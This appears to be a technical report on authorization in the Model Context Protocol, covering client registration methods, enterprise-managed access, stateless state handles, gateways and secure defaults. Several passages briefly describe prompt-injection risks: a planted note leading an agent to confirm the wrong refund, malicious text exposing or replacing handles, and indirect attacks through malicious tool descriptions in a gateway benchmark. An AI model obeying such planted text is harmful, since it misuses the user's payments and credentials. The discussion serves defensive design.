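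The developer hosts one file for all servers, and the identifier still works if a server changes its authorization server. Hosting the file is trivial for a web application, but the developer of a desktop program may need to set up a website for it. The authorization server's operator has to fetch the file from an address that a stranger chose. Without precautions, the stranger could point the authorization server at a system inside the operator's network. Model Context Protocol's post on registration therefore tells operators to block internal addresses and limit the time and size of each download.

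| | Pre-registration | Dynamic Client Registration | Client ID Metadata Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work | The client's developer, once for each authorization server | The operator, who has to manage the records | The developer publishes one file, and each operator builds a safe way to fetch it |
| What identity it establishes | An account that the operator may have checked | Only what the client claims about itself | Control of a web address |
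| What can go wrong | The client has no registration with a new server | Impostors register under any name, and records pile up or disappear | Someone takes over the web address, or an impostor runs on the user's computer |

### Why MCP deprecated Dynamic Client Registration

In July 2025, Carleton and Parecki proposed the published file as an additional registration method in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*. A year later, the maintainers deprecated DCR and told developers of new software to use the file instead. With the file, operators no longer need a public registration page or its growing database. The file also gives them one identifier per application to allow or block, and ties the application's redirect addresses to a website. Under DCR, nearly all the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested let an anonymous registrant supply any redirect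 address.

With this change, operators lose the ability to block one compromised copy of the assistant by its identifier. DCR usually gives each installation its own identifier, but with the published file all copies share one, so an operator would have to revoke the compromised copy's tokens instead. Operators may also accept files only from domains they trust, but maintaining that list brings back some of the work of pre-registration.

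Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) is deprecated but still works. The Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy normally requires maintainers to keep a deprecated feature available for at least twelve months, though they can shorten this to 90 days for an active security risk that can't be fixed in place. The protocol's list of deprecated features allows removal of DCR in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, so the release planned for March 2027 can't remove it.

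Until then, a client meant to connect to as many servers as possible needs code for all three methods, plus a form where users can enter an identifier. Large implementers told the maintainers that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". But removing old features quickly would cut off people whose software hasn't been updated. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 27.9% of clients had adopted the newer of MCP's two web transports by September 2025, although the maintainers had introduced it in March. The maintainers have no shared usage data to show when few people still depend on a feature.

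### What a web address can't prove about a desktop program

A published file can't stop another program on Maya's computer from posing as the assistant by using its `localhost` address. A web application avoids this problem because it receives the login result at its own domain, which an impostor would have to control.

An impostor would have to persuade Maya to run a malicious program and then to approve its request. Publishing a public key in the file would not solve the problem if every copy of the assistant contained the matching private key, because someone could extract the private key from one copy.

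Carleton proposes signed software statements instead. Maya would log in to the assistant company's service, which would issue a short-lived signed statement that the request came from its application. The authorization server would check the signature against the company's published key. An impostor would have to break into the company's service or get through its login process while posing as the real program. Either is harder than copying a name, but the protection still depends on how well the login process can recognise the company's own software.

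Stronger proof would have to come from the operating system, which could attest that a program is genuine and unmodified. In 2025 the maintainers described this as future work that nobody had yet prototyped. The Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 lets authorization servers require extra attestation but doesn't define a method for providing it.

### Approving access once for a whole company

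Even with a genuine assistant, each employee has to approve each server separately, so 30 employees who use ten servers each have to complete 300 approvals. Enterprise-managed authorization replaces these with a decision by the employer's identity provider, the service that runs its staff logins. The maintainers declared this optional MCP extension stable in June 2026 (Carleton, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, 2026).

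For Maya, it would work like this:

1. An administrator allows sales staff to use the payments server through the assistant.
2. Maya logs in to the assistant with her work account.
3. The assistant asks the identity provider for access to the payments server.
4. The identity provider checks the administrator's rule and issues a signed assertion about Maya.
5. The assistant exchanges the assertion for an access token at the payments company's authorization server.

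Maya never sees a consent page for the payments server. The money belongs to her employer, so it makes sense for the employer to decide whether staff may use an assistant to refund it. The employer can also stop Maya from connecting a personal account by mistake, and can review or withdraw access in one place, although tokens already issued may keep working after that.

The arrangement concentrates trust in the identity provider and its administrators. A mistaken rule could connect hundreds of employees to a server that none of them chose, and an intruder with administrator rights could do the same deliberately. Maya also loses the chance to notice an odd request on a consent page, although she may have learned to click through such pages after seeing so many. Model Context Protocol's documentation for the extension therefore describes individual consent as ideal for consumers, who decide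 what can access their own data.

Server developers have to do extra work to support this. Under Anthropic's instructions, their authorization servers must validate signed assertions and return access tokens. The assertion may come from the customer's identity provider or from Claude. If it comes from Claude, the server relies on Anthropic to vouch for the user. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, still issues its own limited tokens after checking the assertion. The payments company could likewise keep its own rules on refunds.

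When the extension launched, the Model Context Protocol project listed one supported identity provider, Okta, along with Claude, the code editor Visual Studio Code and seven server providers. The list shows that some large companies have adopted the extension, but not how much time it saves. The reports of easier setup come from companies that sell or support the extension, and Parecki, who recommends it, works for Okta.

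### What the stateless redesign simplified

Before July 2026, a remote server could open a session and give the client an identifier, which the client had to send with every later request. If the payments company ran three copies of its server, it had to direct each client back to the copy that held its session, or keep the sessions in a shared database. Now each request contains the protocol details the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

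*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argues that sessions had also been unreliable. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, many desktop clients kept one until the user closed the program, and almost no client resumed an old one. A developer who stored data about a half-finished refund in a session couldn't predict when that data would disappear.

Sessions also made tool lists hard to reuse, because a server could offer different tools in each session. If one agent started 20 helpers that each used 10 servers, the helpers might request 200 tool lists. Without sessions, the agent can fetch 10 lists and share them.

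Servers that need to remember something between calls now give the model a handle, such as `refund-7731` in the earlier example. Madabhushi (2026) points out in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* that this can make approvals clearer. With a session, the last call might have been `confirm_refund()`, which doesn't show which refund it would pay. A call to `confirm_refund("refund-7731")` names the refund, so an approval prompt or a log can show it.

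### Which checks developers now have to write

The payments server has to check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller. If Tom sent Maya's handle, the server should refuse it, preferably without revealing that the refund exists. A server with no login can't make this check, so Alexander recommends long random handles that expire. MCP doesn't require any of this, because it treats a handle as ordinary text.

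Like Akamai, Kale (2026) objects in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the redesign leaves enforcement to developers. Kale adds that malicious text in a conversation might expose or replace a handle. But a handle works as a credential only if the server accepts it without checking the caller. Sessions had the same weakness. According to Alexander, MCP's official Python library accepted a session identifier without checking that it belonged to the user making the request.

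Alexander's check wouldn't help if the customer's note led Maya's own agent to confirm the wrong refund, because the handle and the caller would both be hers.

Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn in *Governance as Infrastructure* that slow permission checks may tempt developers to bypass them with one powerful shared credential. The problem arises at companies that used to check a user's permissions once, at the start of a session, and now have to check them on every call. The warning is plausible, but Nwodo and Garg base it on a made-up company and don't measure how often this happens.

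Some developers had also relied on sessions to keep records of calls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, a team at Hugging Face first ran its server without sessions. The server worked well, but the team couldn't track which clients were making which calls, so it added session identifiers. The team would now need to use the caller's login or a trace identifier instead.

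### How much work the migration takes

Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers by how they used session identifiers:

| Use of session identifiers | Share of servers | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | None |
| Standard library code only | 6.3% | Update the library or delete a setting |
| Storing the application's data | 2.5% | Move the data to handles or user accounts |
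| Routing traffic through a proxy or gateway | 0.7% | Design a replacement |
| Storing login data | 0.5% | Replace the identifier and review the login code |

On these figures, only 3.7% of the servers needed more than routine changes. But local servers never used these identifiers, so the share among remote servers is probably higher. The survey also gives an abandoned demonstration the same weight as a server with thousands of users, and it leaves out companies' private code.

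Developers also have to deal with the MCP release's other breaking changes. *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* (2026) explains that a client and a server can't work together if one supports only the new version and the other only the old. Developers who want to serve everyone have to support both. The official TypeScript library can do this with one setting, but it doesn't recreate the old sessions, so developers whose clients depend on those sessions have to run the old code alongside the new.

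The release removed sessions without the twelve-month notice period it introduced for other features. Alexander's reason is that clients couldn't safely reuse tool lists while any server might still have sessions. The maintainers concede that the change was disruptive, but they expect developers who adopt the July version to be able to adopt later ones without rewriting the same code (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

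Early guides added to the uncertainty. A week before the release, *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) advised developers to replace DCR with explicit registration, but warned them to check the final version, which recommends the published file instead.

### Checks in each server or in one gateway

An employer that uses 20 servers can put one gateway in front of them all, or ask each server's provider to enforce the employer's rules. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a design with checks inside each server. Providers can adopt it one at a time, but servers without the checks remain unprotected. A payments server is also best placed to check a refund, because it has a record of what the customer originally paid.

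A gateway lets the shop write a rule once and apply it to every server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that this moves the work from individual users to security administrators and adds a network step to each call. *Mandato* (2026) says that neither agents nor servers need to be modified. However, it prevents agents from bypassing the gateway only if servers refuse all other connections, so each operator would at least have to change the server's settings.

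The gateway also becomes a single point of failure. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) denies any action it can't record, so a fault in the log could stop every agent in the company. A gateway that lets calls through during a fault may allow ones it should block, as the attack on LiteLLM's gateway showed. The gateway may also be a more valuable target for an intruder than any one server. In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, the gateway's machine holds the access rules, the users' signing keys and the stored credentials for other services.

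The controls also reduce privacy. Since July 2026, web requests have carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route a refund request without reading the message. But to enforce a $50 refund limit, the gateway has to read the amount, and it can then usually read the customer's details too. If another company runs the gateway, that company receives data from all 20 servers.

How a gateway presents tools also affects the agent's performance. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways on 524 tasks, with as many as 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Some gateways showed the model every tool, while others let it search for what it needed. With GPT-5.1, agents completed more tasks when they had the full list. With GPT-5.4, the difference disappeared, and the gateways with search did better once there were many irrelevant tools.

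With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks also succeeded much less often on the searching gateways, almost entirely because fewer attacks through malicious tools succeeded. A likely reason is that the model was shown fewer of the malicious tools' descriptions. The experiment didn't test logins or spending limits, so it is evidence about how gateways present tools, not how well they enforce permissions.

A gateway and a server can check different things. The shop's gateway could block refunds above $50 at every payments provider, and the payments server could check the original payment. *Bounded Agents* likewise treats the gateway as an addition to each service's own authorization. Nwodo and Garg recommend using the gateway only as a coarse filter, because the server must check whether the caller may act on a particular record.

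### Evidence on developers' time

The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in their July announcement that authorization is where implementers "spend most of their integration time". They based this on a year of discussions and gave no figures for hours spent. The claim is plausible, given how many steps the login flow has, but it doesn't show which steps take longest or whether the July changes reduced the work.

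In *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025), a research team reports that managing OAuth tokens and renewals on hosted servers added complexity, so the team ran the servers on users' own machines instead. Users still logged in to the research service behind the servers.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 confirmed faults from 473 actively maintained projects into 27 types. The 55 developers surveyed for the study had encountered an average of 20 of these types. In one recurring problem, a server accepted a setting but did not enforce it. If that happened with a security setting, the developer might believe that a check was on when it was not. The study shows that such faults are widespread, but it does not measure how long developers spend on security.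 Its data date from September 2025, before the last two releases.

Conformance tests can find some of these mistakes. According to Model Context Protocol, the official Ruby library passed all the tests for both versions of MCP that the maintainers score. But a server can use a conforming library and still have no login.

### Optional security and secure defaults

The argument for keeping the core protocol small is that every new rule makes more work for everyone, since library authors have to implement it in several programming languages and new developers have to learn it. Some servers also gain little from a login. ddidentity's *MCP Authentication* compares OAuth for a local server to "demanding a passport to walk between rooms in your own house". This understates the risk from other programs on the same computer, as in the MCP Inspector case, but it fits a simple tool that reads the user's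 own files. Extensions let a company add stricter controls without imposing them on a public weather server.

The argument against making security optional is that developers often leave it out. About 40% of the servers in the scan by Zhou and colleagues had no authentication, although many of these seemed to be tests without sensitive data. Developers who do use credentials may handle them badly. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) lists insecure credential storage among the main obstacles to adopting MCP. Leaving security out may also hurt someone other than the developer, since an open payments server would cost the shop money.

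A secure default is a compromise between the two. The protocol could leave authorization optional while its libraries turned it on for any server that accepts connections from the internet. A library might work like this:

```text
start_server()                refuse requests without a valid token
start_server(public = true)   accept requests from anyone
```

The weather server's developer would add one setting, which a reviewer could find in the code. The payments server's developer could no longer leave the server open by forgetting a step. The library would still need to know which authorization server to trust, so with this default an unfinished server would not work until somebody set up a login.

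That delay is the main objection. A developer in a hurry might copy the `public` setting from a tutorial, or choose a weak token like some of those Padilla found, to get the server running. To test this fairly, researchers could give similar developers libraries with different defaults, then compare how long they took and how many of their servers were still open a month later.
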